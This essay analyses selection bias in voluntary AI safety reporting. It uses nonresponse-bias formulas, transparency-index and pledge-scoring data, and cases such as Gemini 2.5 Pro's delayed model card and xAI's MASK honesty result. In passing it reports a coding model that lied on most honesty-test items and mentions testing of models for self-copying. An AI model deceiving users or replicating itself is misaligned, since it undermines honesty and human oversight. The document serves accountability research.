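# Selection bias in voluntary AI safety reporting: how to read the reports when some developers publish none

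## Voluntary safety reports and the developers missing from them

A voluntary safety report is any safety assessment that an AI developer publishes without being legally required to. Companies that build large AI models publish these reports on their models' dangerous capabilities, the safeguards around the models and their own procedures. Outsiders use the reports to judge individual companies and the industry as a whole. Some companies choose not to publish. If those companies tend to have worse results, the published reports make the industry look safer than it is. Statisticians call this error selection bias.

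### What developers publish, and who relies on it

The most familiar kind of report is the system card, or model card, which a developer releases with a model to describe its properties, tests and safeguards. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) listed what developers could disclose about safety: results of internal and external evaluations, incidents and near misses, evidence of capabilities such as deception or weapons development, and measures taken against misuse. They noted that the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini already reported some of this information.

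A safety framework is a more general document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Several developers have published one since 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Developers often promise further reports in their frameworks. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to releasing the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying a model, but allows redactions to protect safety or intellectual property.

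A compliance report covers whether a developer then keeps to its framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined how outside reviewers could check this, and found that Anthropic and the technology company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews. They give options for what the company discloses to the public afterwards, ranging from a detailed report to nothing. If the company discloses nothing, a review could find serious failures without the public learning that it had taken place.

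Developers also answer questionnaires. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, sent 35 questions to nine companies for the grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and five answered. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked companies to submit reports on their own practices, but had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies they scored. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, uses its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, launched in February 2025, to ask organisations how they carry out the 11 actions in a G7 code of conduct. The first round produced 25 reports.

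Some safety reporting that used to be voluntary is now required by law. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new one, according to the statute text on CounselStack. The legislature's stated reason was that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", as quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases. But according to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks, so developers still decide much of what they disclose. A developer that has published nothing may also have reported a good deal privately to a regulator. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*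 (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) makes recommendations both for public system cards and for the private periodic reports that regulators in California, New York and the European Union receive.

Safety reports have many kinds of readers. Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the people who implement a safety framework and essentially everyone else, including customers, developers who build on the model, governments, the public and even the company's own board. Rival developers are also readers, because some define acceptable risk by what their competitors have already deployed. Wan and colleagues add journalists and investors. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* predicts that transparency reports and risk assessments will become a normal part of procurement, fundraising and acquisitions.

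Many of these readers never open a system card and see only a grade or headline that someone else derived from one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute's grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, and it named the four companies that had not answered the survey. Someone given just the letter grades cannot tell which companies did not answer.

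### What a report can show

A published report can support three claims, from weakest to strongest: that the developer ran a test, that it met a standard, and that the model is safe. Suppose a system card gives the results of a test of whether a model can break into computer networks unaided. The card is fair evidence that the developer ran the test. If the score is below the threshold that the developer's framework sets for this ability, the developer has also met its standard on this point. Whether the model is safe depends on other questions, including whether the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the real danger is something nobody tested.

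Homewood and colleagues separate the second claim from the third by distinguishing compliance reviews, which assess whether a company followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that frameworks differ in their risk thresholds, in how often developers must test, and in what developers must do when a model crosses a threshold, such as pausing development or deleting the model's weights. Two developers can therefore comply fully with their own frameworks while meeting quite different standards.

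Even the weakest claim can be hard to check, because another laboratory cannot repeat a test unless someone has documented how the model was prompted. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results to different kinds of reader, includes a plain-language notice for cases where this detail is missing. Readers can also easily mistake participation in a scheme for certification. The OECD warns on its page that it does not review or verify submissions, and that its recognition of a participant does not certify compliance with the code.

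"Compliance" below means the middle of the three claims, that a developer meets some standard that applies to the whole group. It is the easiest of the three to count, but a high compliance rate does not by itself mean that the industry is safe.

### How silence distorts the average

In a hypothetical industry of 20 developers with one shared safety standard, 12 comply and eight do not. Each developer knows its own result and chooses whether to publish it. Nine of the compliant developers publish, and so does one of the noncompliant ones.

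| | Comply | Do not comply | Share complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a report | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Silent | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| All 20 developers | 12 | 8 | 60% |

Someone who reads every published report correctly will conclude that 90% of developers comply, when the true figure is 60%. The reports contain no false statements, so the error comes entirely from treating the ten developers that published as representative of all 20.

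The size of the error follows from two quantities. Call the share of silent developers *s*, the average among publishers *P* and the average among the silent *Q*. The true average is a weighted mix of the two groups, (1 − *s*)*P* + *sQ*. Subtract this from *P*, which is what the reader sees, and what remains is *s*(*P* − *Q*). In words:

bias = share silent × (average among publishers − average among the silent)

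In the example, half the developers publish no reports and the two groups differ by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the bias is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or the 30 points between 90% and 60%.

Survey researchers have long used this formula because people who refuse to answer a survey pose the same problem. Groves and Couper illustrate it in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse* with household spending on clothing. Those who answer spend an average of $201 a quarter. If 5% do not answer and they spend an average of $228, the survey's average is only $1.35 too low. If 40% do not answer and they spend $501, it is $120 too low, an error of 37%. A low refusal rate with the large spending difference and a high refusal rate with the small one produce errors of roughly similar size ($15 and $10.80).

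Because the formula is a product, the bias disappears only if every developer publishes or if the silent developers are, on average, like those that publish. Suppose that in the industry of 20, half of the compliant developers publish (six of 12) and so do half of the others (four of eight). Ten developers are silent, as before, but six of the ten that publish are compliant, which gives the correct rate of 60%. Or suppose that 19 developers publish and the one silent developer fails the standard. The reports then show a rate of 12 in 19, or 63%, which is only about three points too high even though the compliance rate among silent developers is zero.

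Counting the developers that publish no reports is therefore not enough to judge how misleading the published reports are. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the share of people who did not respond to a survey and the measured bias. It also describes surveys of volunteering in the United States, which overstate how common volunteering is because volunteers are more likely to respond. AI safety reporting seems to follow the same pattern as the volunteering surveys, because the trait under study also drives the decision to respond, and a developer will often know its test results before it decides whether to publish them.

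Under the formula, the error could also make the industry look worse than it is. This would happen if the careful developers were the ones that didn't publish, perhaps for reasons of secrecy, because *P* would then be lower than *Q*.

*Q* is usually unknown because the developers it describes have not reported. The Future of Life Institute's index is a partial exception, since its reviewers graded all nine companies, using public evidence for those that did not answer its survey. On a scale that runs to 4.3, the five companies that answered have an average overall score of 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that did not. A reader who saw only the five would overestimate the group's average by 4/9 × 1.25, or about 0.56. However, answering the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators, and the answers gave reviewers evidence that they lacked for the other four companies, so part of the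 gap may come from not answering rather than from worse safety practice. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

Missing reports can distort counts and comparisons between groups as well as averages. A reader who counts failures in the 20-developer example finds one, when there are eight. Suppose a second industry also has 20 developers, 12 of which comply, but all of them publish. Its reports show 60% compliance, which looks far worse than the first industry's 90%, though the industries differ only in which developers publish. Groves and Couper show that the biases in such a comparison cancel if both groups have the same share of nonrespondents and the same gap between respondents and nonrespondents. If the shares differ, the biases generally don't cancel.

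### False reports and weak tests

Even when every developer publishes, false reporting or a weak test can make the reports misleading. Suppose all 20 developers publish, and three of the eight that fail the standard claim to have met it. The reports then show 15 of 20 complying, or 75%, which is 15 points above the true rate of 60%. If everyone instead reports honestly but the agreed test misses half of the failures, four of the eight failing developers pass, and the reports show 80%. In that case, the developers may sincerely believe their own results.

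The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", where an organisation appears safe by satisfying formal metrics that do little for actual safety. Such metrics would mislead even if every developer published them honestly and in full.

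Errors from silence and from false claims can also add up. If the one failing developer that published in the original case, where ten developers were silent, had claimed success, the reports would show 100% compliance against a true 60%. Silence would account for 30 points of the error and the false claim for 10. An auditor who corrected every published report would remove only the 10. Pressure on the silent developers to publish would address the other 30, but it might bring in worse reports. The National Research Council describes a study of two American household surveys which concluded that efforts to reduce nonresponse can lower the quality of the data.

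A developer that publishes a report but leaves out the awkward results is a borderline case. Survey researchers treat a skipped question much as they treat a refused interview, and the same formula applies to each question separately.

To judge a group of developers from voluntary reports, a reader first lists the group's members and counts how many have published. The next questions are why the others have not and how much their silence should count against them. The reader can check that judgement against experience from other industries and evidence that developers do not control, then use the results to correct the estimate for the whole group. The last step is to write reporting rules under which fewer developers can stay silent.

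## Listing every developer and counting who has published

A list of developers compiled from published system cards leaves out every company that has published nothing. To avoid this, the reader needs to make the list before opening any reports, using a rule for inclusion that doesn't depend on publishing, and to decide in advance which kind of report to count and what cut-off date to use.

### Choosing the group

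Pledges provide the most definite lists of developers because the signatories' names are public. If signatories promised to publish something, those that haven't published have also broken their promise. Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and promised to publish safety frameworks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But signing is voluntary too, so a company that dislikes scrutiny can stay off the list by not signing. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, as not having signed, so a count limited to signatories leaves them out.

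A threshold based on computing power or revenue covers companies whether or not they have made promises, but applying it requires figures that the companies may not disclose. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, only IBM and Writer, a startup that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computing power they used to train their main model. Wan and colleagues add that developers were most secretive about the models that outsiders estimate used the most computing power. The reader therefore has to rely on those estimates to decide which developers that have published nothing exceed the threshold. Revenue is easier to find for publicly traded companies than for startups.

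A reader can avoid this work by using the list of companies that an index's organisers chose or approached, but that list depends on the organisers' judgement. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies using a public leaderboard of models and evidence of continued investment, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection.

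The share of developers that are silent depends heavily on which group is counted. Seven companies sent Wan and colleagues a report for the 2025 index, and the rows below all describe that round of reporting.

| Group | Developers | Submitted | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the researchers contacted | 23 | 7 | 70% |
| The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index | 9 | 3 | 67% |
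| Companies that received a score in 2025 | 13 | 7 | 46% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| Companies with scores in both 2024 and 2025 | 9 | 7 | 22% |

The bottom row is low mainly because all nine of its companies submitted a report in 2024, so it includes only companies with a record of cooperating. Setting a high revenue threshold for inclusion would also change the result, because it would add Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all declined to take part, and would probably drop Writer and AI21 Labs, two startups that submitted and scored near the top.

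Which row to use depends on the question. Someone asking about the companies with the most capable models could reasonably use the nine in the second row, while a buyer comparing suppliers across the market needs something closer to the full 23. If two groups seem equally defensible, giving both figures is safer than picking one after seeing the results.

Which developers count as silent depends as much on the kind of report as on the group of developers. Only four of the 13 companies tested their main model for risks before release and published the results when they released it: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Anthropic published these results but did not submit a report to the index, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Writer submitted reports but did not publish such results at release.

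A company can also publish a report for one model and not the next. Meta released a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4, so its record would look different depending on whether we count companies or models. Names also need care, because the same developer can appear on different lists as Zhipu AI and Z.ai, or as Google and Google DeepMind.

### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

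In late April 2025, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers and asked each to report on its main model against 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics ranging from training data sources to whistleblower protection. Companies had four weeks, or up to six with an extension. The seven that submitted reports were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. All seven had also taken part in 2024, when the researchers contacted 19 developers and received 14 reports.

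Some of the fall from 14 to seven may reflect changes in the industry rather than developers becoming less willing to take part. The index leaves out developers that released no new model in 2025, and at least one earlier participant, Aleph Alpha, has since changed its business model.

The researchers wanted to include the most important developers that did not take part, so they scored six of them from public documents. They chose xAI and Anthropic for their technical position, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models and Mistral to represent Europe. They did not score the rest. 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined, while Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply. The paper gives the number left out as ten but names only these nine.

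One company told the researchers that it did not consider itself an AI developer. A second argued that this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and a third said that its team was too busy. The three highest scorers all sell to businesses, which counts against the second company's argument.

| Developer | Score out of 100 | Submitted a report |
|---|---|---|
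| IBM | 95 | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | No |
| Google | 41 | Yes |
| Amazon | 39 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No |
| Meta | 31 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | No |
| Mistral | 18 | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | No |
| xAI | 14 | No |

The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba were calculated from other figures in the paper. Wan and colleagues report that the two companies average 29 and differ on 12 indicators, three of which only Alibaba satisfies. DeepSeek alone must satisfy the other nine, so it scores six points higher, with 32 to Alibaba's 26. The paper is inconsistent about Anthropic and Meta. One passage gives them 43 and 28, but 46 and 31 fit the paper's overall average.

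The scores measure how much a company discloses, so a company could earn a high one by describing poor safety practices in detail. They are still useful here because they cover some companies that did not submit reports. The seven that submitted average 54.1 and the six that did not average 25.0, a gap of 29.1 points. Under the bias formula, a reader who saw only the submitted reports would overestimate the average of the 13 by 6/13 × 29.1, or about 13 points (54 instead of 41). The average for all 23 developers could fall anywhere in a wide range, because ten have no score.

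Submitting a report itself raises a company's score, because the company can include facts that no outsider could have found, so only part of the 29-point gap can be put down to some companies being more open than others. On 59% of the indicators about data, computing power and other inputs to training, only companies that had submitted reports earned a point. Companies that submitted reports in 2024 made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If submitting was worth about as many points in 2025, it would account for more than half of the gap. This is a rough guess, because the researchers replaced or altered 91 of the 100 indicators between the two editions and new information does not always earn a point.

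Wan and colleagues also looked at six indicators that a company satisfies by making something public, such as its terms of use or the model itself, so submitting could not help. Submitters satisfied an average of 4.6 of the six, and non-submitters 3.5. Non-submitters therefore seem somewhat less open even where they had the same chance to score. But six indicators are too few to show how much of the 29 points this explains, and whether a company gives its model away may depend more on its business than on its attitude to scrutiny.

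Searching public documents also produces errors. To check their work on the six non-submitters, the researchers had an AI agent do the same search. On average, the agent found relevant information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. They used both sets of findings in the scores. Someone working alone from company websites will probably miss a good deal, and each omission makes a developer seem to have published less than it has.

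Companies that did not submit a report do not necessarily disclose little, and Anthropic is the clearest example. It outscored four of the seven submitters. The submitters' average is high in large part because of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, and the other four average 36.5. Anthropic also took part in the review, in which the researchers sent draft scores to all 13 companies and invited corrections, raising the average score by almost ten points. DeepSeek took part too, so "did not submit" can describe companies that were involved in this way as well as companies that were not involved at all. The researchers say it is unclear whether Anthropic put in less effort overall than in 2024, when it wrote its own report.

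Anthropic and Mistral submitted in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by five points and Mistral's by 37. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29, even though both continued to submit. Readers therefore can't correct a non-submitter's score by adding back a standard penalty.

The choice of companies also affects the trend. The index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the 2025 average includes four companies new to the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), none of which submitted. The nine companies with scores in both years averaged 49 in 2025, so adding the newcomers lowered the average by more than eight points. Openness still seems to have declined, since seven of those nine companies scored lower than before, but by less than the overall average suggests.

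### Scoring silence as failure

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary pledges to the White House, and Apple signed in 2024. The pledges included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the pledges into 30 indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was about 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

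A company earned a point if the researchers found public documents of its own showing that it had done what the indicator described. It earned nothing if its documents fell short or if it had published none. Yet only one of the eight pledges, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could keep the other seven and score zero on them. They defend the rule by arguing that the pledges were public and prominent and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. The rule is reasonable for scoring public accountability, but it is a poor way to find out whether companies kept their word, which is the question in the study's title.

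The problem is worst for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The study gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, and the lower figure fits the company scores. The researchers accept that companies have an ordinary reason to keep quiet about security, since describing a defence in full can weaken it. They also note that some signatories hardly develop models, so the pledge was barely relevant to them.

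Wan and colleagues later found much more disclosure. Eight of their 13 companies disclosed how they prevent the theft or unauthorised release of their main model's weights, and the researchers credit the index with prompting some companies to make new disclosures. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The two results are hard to compare directly because only six companies appear in both studies, the index uses one indicator where the pledge study uses three, and some companies may have improved their security in the meantime. Still, at least some companies probably scored zero in the pledge study because they had not published information that they might disclose if asked directly.

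The pledge study's scores for watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so that people can identify it, show the opposite error. Fourteen of the 16 companies received full scores, but many of them earned the points automatically because they make no audio or image models. The average is 92% for all the companies and 84% for the eight that do make such models. A scale of one and zero cannot record that a question does not apply to a company, and here this made the group look better.

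### Coding what a developer has not disclosed

A reader can avoid both errors by recording more than two values. A spreadsheet with a row for each developer and a column for each question is enough.

| What the reader found | Code | Score in the White House study |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the developer does it | Done | 1 |
| Evidence that the developer does not do it | Not done | 0 |
| A statement that the developer will not disclose it | Refused | 0 |
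| Nothing sufficient, after a search | Not found | 0 |
| The question does not apply to the developer | Not applicable | 1 for watermarking |

"Refused" and "not found" both mean that the information is missing, but they should be separate codes because the searcher may have missed information marked "not found". In the 2025 index, Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information on 33 and Google on 30. Further searching is unlikely to change those entries.

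Some developers do not have the information themselves. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider, for instance, may not know how much energy they used. Wan and colleagues awarded the point if a developer said it lacked the information and named the company that had it. A reader who wants the energy figure needs a separate code for this case, because the developer has been open but the figure is still missing.

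With these codes, the weight-security result is that five companies published evidence of some protection and the researchers did not find sufficient evidence for the other 11. This wording doesn't imply that those 11 companies left their models unprotected. Anyone who wants to count all silence as failure can still merge the middle rows, but recovering them from a record of only ones and zeros would require repeating the search.

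Two people should score the same material independently, since judgements of what counts as sufficient evidence vary. The two scorers in the White House study initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 decisions, which Wang and colleagues attribute largely to vague wording in the pledges and uneven detail in the companies' documents. Scorers for the 2025 index, which had more precise indicators, disagreed on about a tenth of 1,300 decisions. Recording when and where each person searched also helps others later tell a new disclosure from an old one that both scorers missed.

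### Seoul, Hiroshima and the Future of Life Institute

The latest full count for the Seoul commitments dates from November 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the 20 signatories (40%) had not published a safety framework, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI). The other 12 had, which matches the number of frameworks that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed.

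The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also gives a figure of at least 12, but for companies that had "published or announced" a framework, whether or not they had signed in Seoul. Counts need dates because more than half of those companies announced their frameworks in 2025, so a count at the end of 2024 would have been less than half as large.

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, which uses information collected until 3 June 2026, has newer evidence on some of the signatories. It covers nine companies, seven of which had signed in Seoul. Five of those seven had published a framework, but Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had not, two years after signing. The share without a published framework is two in seven among the signatories, and four in nine if DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, are included.

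Participation in the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework is lower among the same companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted reports, and the other six had not. Three of those six are Chinese, and the Future of Life Institute marks them as based outside the G7. If the reader excludes them as companies the framework was not meant for, the share that had not reported falls from two thirds to a half. A reader could not calculate such a share from the framework's 25 first-round reports without a list of the organisations that could have reported.

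Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, although xAI had answered the one for the previous edition. The institute still includes companies that don't answer, and does not automatically give them a zero. Its reviewers decide how to weigh the indicators in each of six areas.

Skipping the survey can still lower a company's grade, since taking part is an indicator and the answers serve as evidence. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but Meta and Google DeepMind gave the reviewers something to assess through survey answers or related documents. Because the indicators have no fixed weights, nobody can calculate how much a missing survey lowered a particular company's grade. The effect may sometimes be small. Z.ai answered the survey and scored 0.88 overall, while Alibaba did not and scored 0.87.

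Reviewers left to decide the matter can also interpret the same lack of information differently. On governance at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. In effect, the first group coded the companies as "not found", and the second gave some weight to the absence of reports. That absence is weak evidence, since a company with no reporting channel may produce few reports.

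The institute says participation in its survey has grown. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that there was little or no interest in taking part at first. Over roughly the same period, submissions to the Foundation Model Transparency Index halved, so developers' willingness to report shows no single trend.

Putting the four exercises side by side for the nine companies shows how much silence depends on which report is in question.

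| Developer | Transparency index report, 2025 | Seoul safety framework | Hiroshima report | Safety index survey, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | No |
| Z.ai | No | Signed, not published | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Signed, not published | No | No |
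| Alibaba | No | Did not sign | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | Did not sign | No | No |

Only OpenAI and Google took part in all four, and Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek took part in none. The other four companies took part in some but not others, so the label "silent developer" makes sense only for a particular report. Judged by the first column alone, Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, would be grouped with Mistral, which has the lowest.

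## Finding out why a developer has not published

One company said it stayed out of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index because its team was busy. That explanation gives no information about safety, since a company that had failed its own tests could have said the same. To judge what a missing report implies about compliance, a reader needs evidence of why it is missing beyond the developer's word.

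### Eight reasons and their signs

| Reason for silence | What it implies about compliance | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed the assessment | It does not comply | It reports on its other models but not this one, or a regular report stops |
| It never made the assessment | Unknown, unless the standard requires testing, in which case it does not comply | It publishes capability scores without risk results |
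| It had not finished the assessment at release | It breaks any rule that requires testing first, but the result could go either way | A report appears weeks later, or outside testers get the model only after release |
| Publishing would create legal liability or prove a broken promise | Some doubt about compliance, at least in the developer's own mind | Reports stop or become vaguer when a law or promise takes effect |
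| The results would help attackers or rivals | Little | It gives the details to a government and publishes the conclusion |
| It has too few staff | Little about the result, though a small team may also test less | It is small and publishes few technical documents of any kind |
| It uses another channel | Nothing until the reader finds the other report | The other report covers the same model and the same tests |
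| It rejects the standard or says that it does not apply | Unknown, since it may never have measured itself against the standard | It gives an explanation that outsiders can check, and applies it to all its models |

Most of these signs could have more than one explanation. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* reported that when Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it promoted the model's capabilities without mentioning safety. A company that can run and publicise capability tests probably has the staff to write up safety tests too. But we can't tell from the announcement whether the model had failed those tests, or whether Google had skipped them, not finished them or decided to hold back the results. If a developer is silent about only one model, a general shortage of staff is also unlikely, but the model may have failed its tests, the report may be late, or the developer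 may claim that the model is exempt.

Asking a developer is sometimes the quickest way to find out whether it ran a test. In 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the companies' pledges to the White House explicitly mentioned this ability. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not test for it specifically, so there was no missing result to publish. The spokesperson said that Meta did test for autonomous hacking skills, which could be a precursor.

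A developer that cites secrecy can usually still answer a yes-or-no question of this kind. The Seoul commitments allow signatories to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial details, but signatories are supposed to share the fuller version with their home governments. A developer that uses this exception should therefore be able to name the government that has its report. A private report supports the secrecy explanation but doesn't show that the developer passed.

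Fear of leaks can be a legitimate reason for not publishing. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, so a developer may hesitate to let even a private reviewer see its systems. They also point out that some costs of an outside review are fixed regardless of its scope, so small companies find reviews hardest to afford.

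Liability is a harder reason to interpret because it can also deter a developer that complies from publishing. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Even a developer that believes it has kept its promises therefore has a reason to leave out details that a regulator could dispute.

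Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a new compliance framework, separate from its more detailed voluntary policy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group The Midas Project, describes the framework as much thinner than the policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Gallagher sees this as an attempt to minimise the company's legal commitments. The timing fits that reading, but it is not evidence that Anthropic was breaking the voluntary policy.

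### Why a developer that fails tends to stay silent

If a developer's model fails a test in its safety framework and the developer publishes the result, it could lose customers, face questions from regulators and have the result quoted by rivals. If it publishes nothing, readers have to guess which of the eight reasons above applies, several of which are harmless. Some of their suspicion will also fall on developers whose models passed but whose staff were too busy to publish. Each of these developers makes silence safer for developers whose models failed, because it gives readers another harmless explanation for not publishing.

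xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, experienced the cost of publishing in August 2025. Its new safety framework ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and published a rate of 71.9%. Gallagher and another critic, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, both used the figure to argue that xAI had broken its own rule. xAI had argued in the model card that Grok Code Fast 1 had weaker dangerous capabilities than its main model, Grok 4, and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Had xAI left out the number, the critics would have had to run the test themselves.

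The case also shows that developers sometimes publish a failure. OpenAI came close to doing so in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in its framework, and called the wording ambiguous.

A developer can also avoid the choice by deciding that the model passed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a different finding could have forced the company to slow down. He did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But if such pressure does sway a developer, that developer will have no failing result to withhold.

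A developer has an incentive to publish a failure if it expects someone else to reveal it. Outsiders can test any model that the public can use, and publishing first lets the developer present its explanation alongside the bad result. Publishing can also help the developer if readers give it credit for candour, which is most likely when it has a remedy to announce. If nobody enforces the standard, admitting a failure may do the developer little harm. Heavier penalties for failing would therefore give developers more reason to stay silent, unless they were also penalised for silence.

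### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In 2023 it had promised the White House to publish a report on every major model more powerful than the current state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 2 April, Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

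The next day, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, was more specific. She said the release was experimental and that Google would publish a card when the model was ready for its production launch. TIME pointed out that Google had already offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

Google had some precedent for the explanation. On its *Model cards* page, Google DeepMind notes that it released an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, only as an experimental model, which suggests that it treats experimental models differently. But OpenAI (2025) had published a system card for GPT-4.5 a month earlier, even though it called that release a research preview.

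Google published the short *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. In it, Google said that it would produce a detailed technical report once per model family and reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested two possible reasons for the delay and lack of detail (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until it released the model to everyone. Google said that any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

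Google published the results on 28 April in a 17-page document, and in more detail that summer in a technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It found that the model reached none of its critical capability levels, the points at which it thinks a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. But the model had passed an early-warning threshold for assisting cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the critical level. It solved six of 12 hacking challenges designed for experienced professionals. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

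A reader who took the silence in April as a sign of a failed test would therefore have been wrong, at least according to Google's own results. It is harder to rule out that the testing was late. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. But Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after release, so the institute's check could not have informed the decision to launch. The statement of 2 April mentioned internal "assurance evaluations" before release, but not whether these included the tests in Google's safety framework. It remains unknown which of Bankston's two explanations is right.

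### GPT-4.1, April 2025

OpenAI said that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI published system cards for those two models and for GPT-4.5, so GPT-4.1 was the exception. OpenAI did report capability results for GPT-4.1, including that human graders preferred the model's websites to those built by its predecessor, GPT-4o, 80% of the time.

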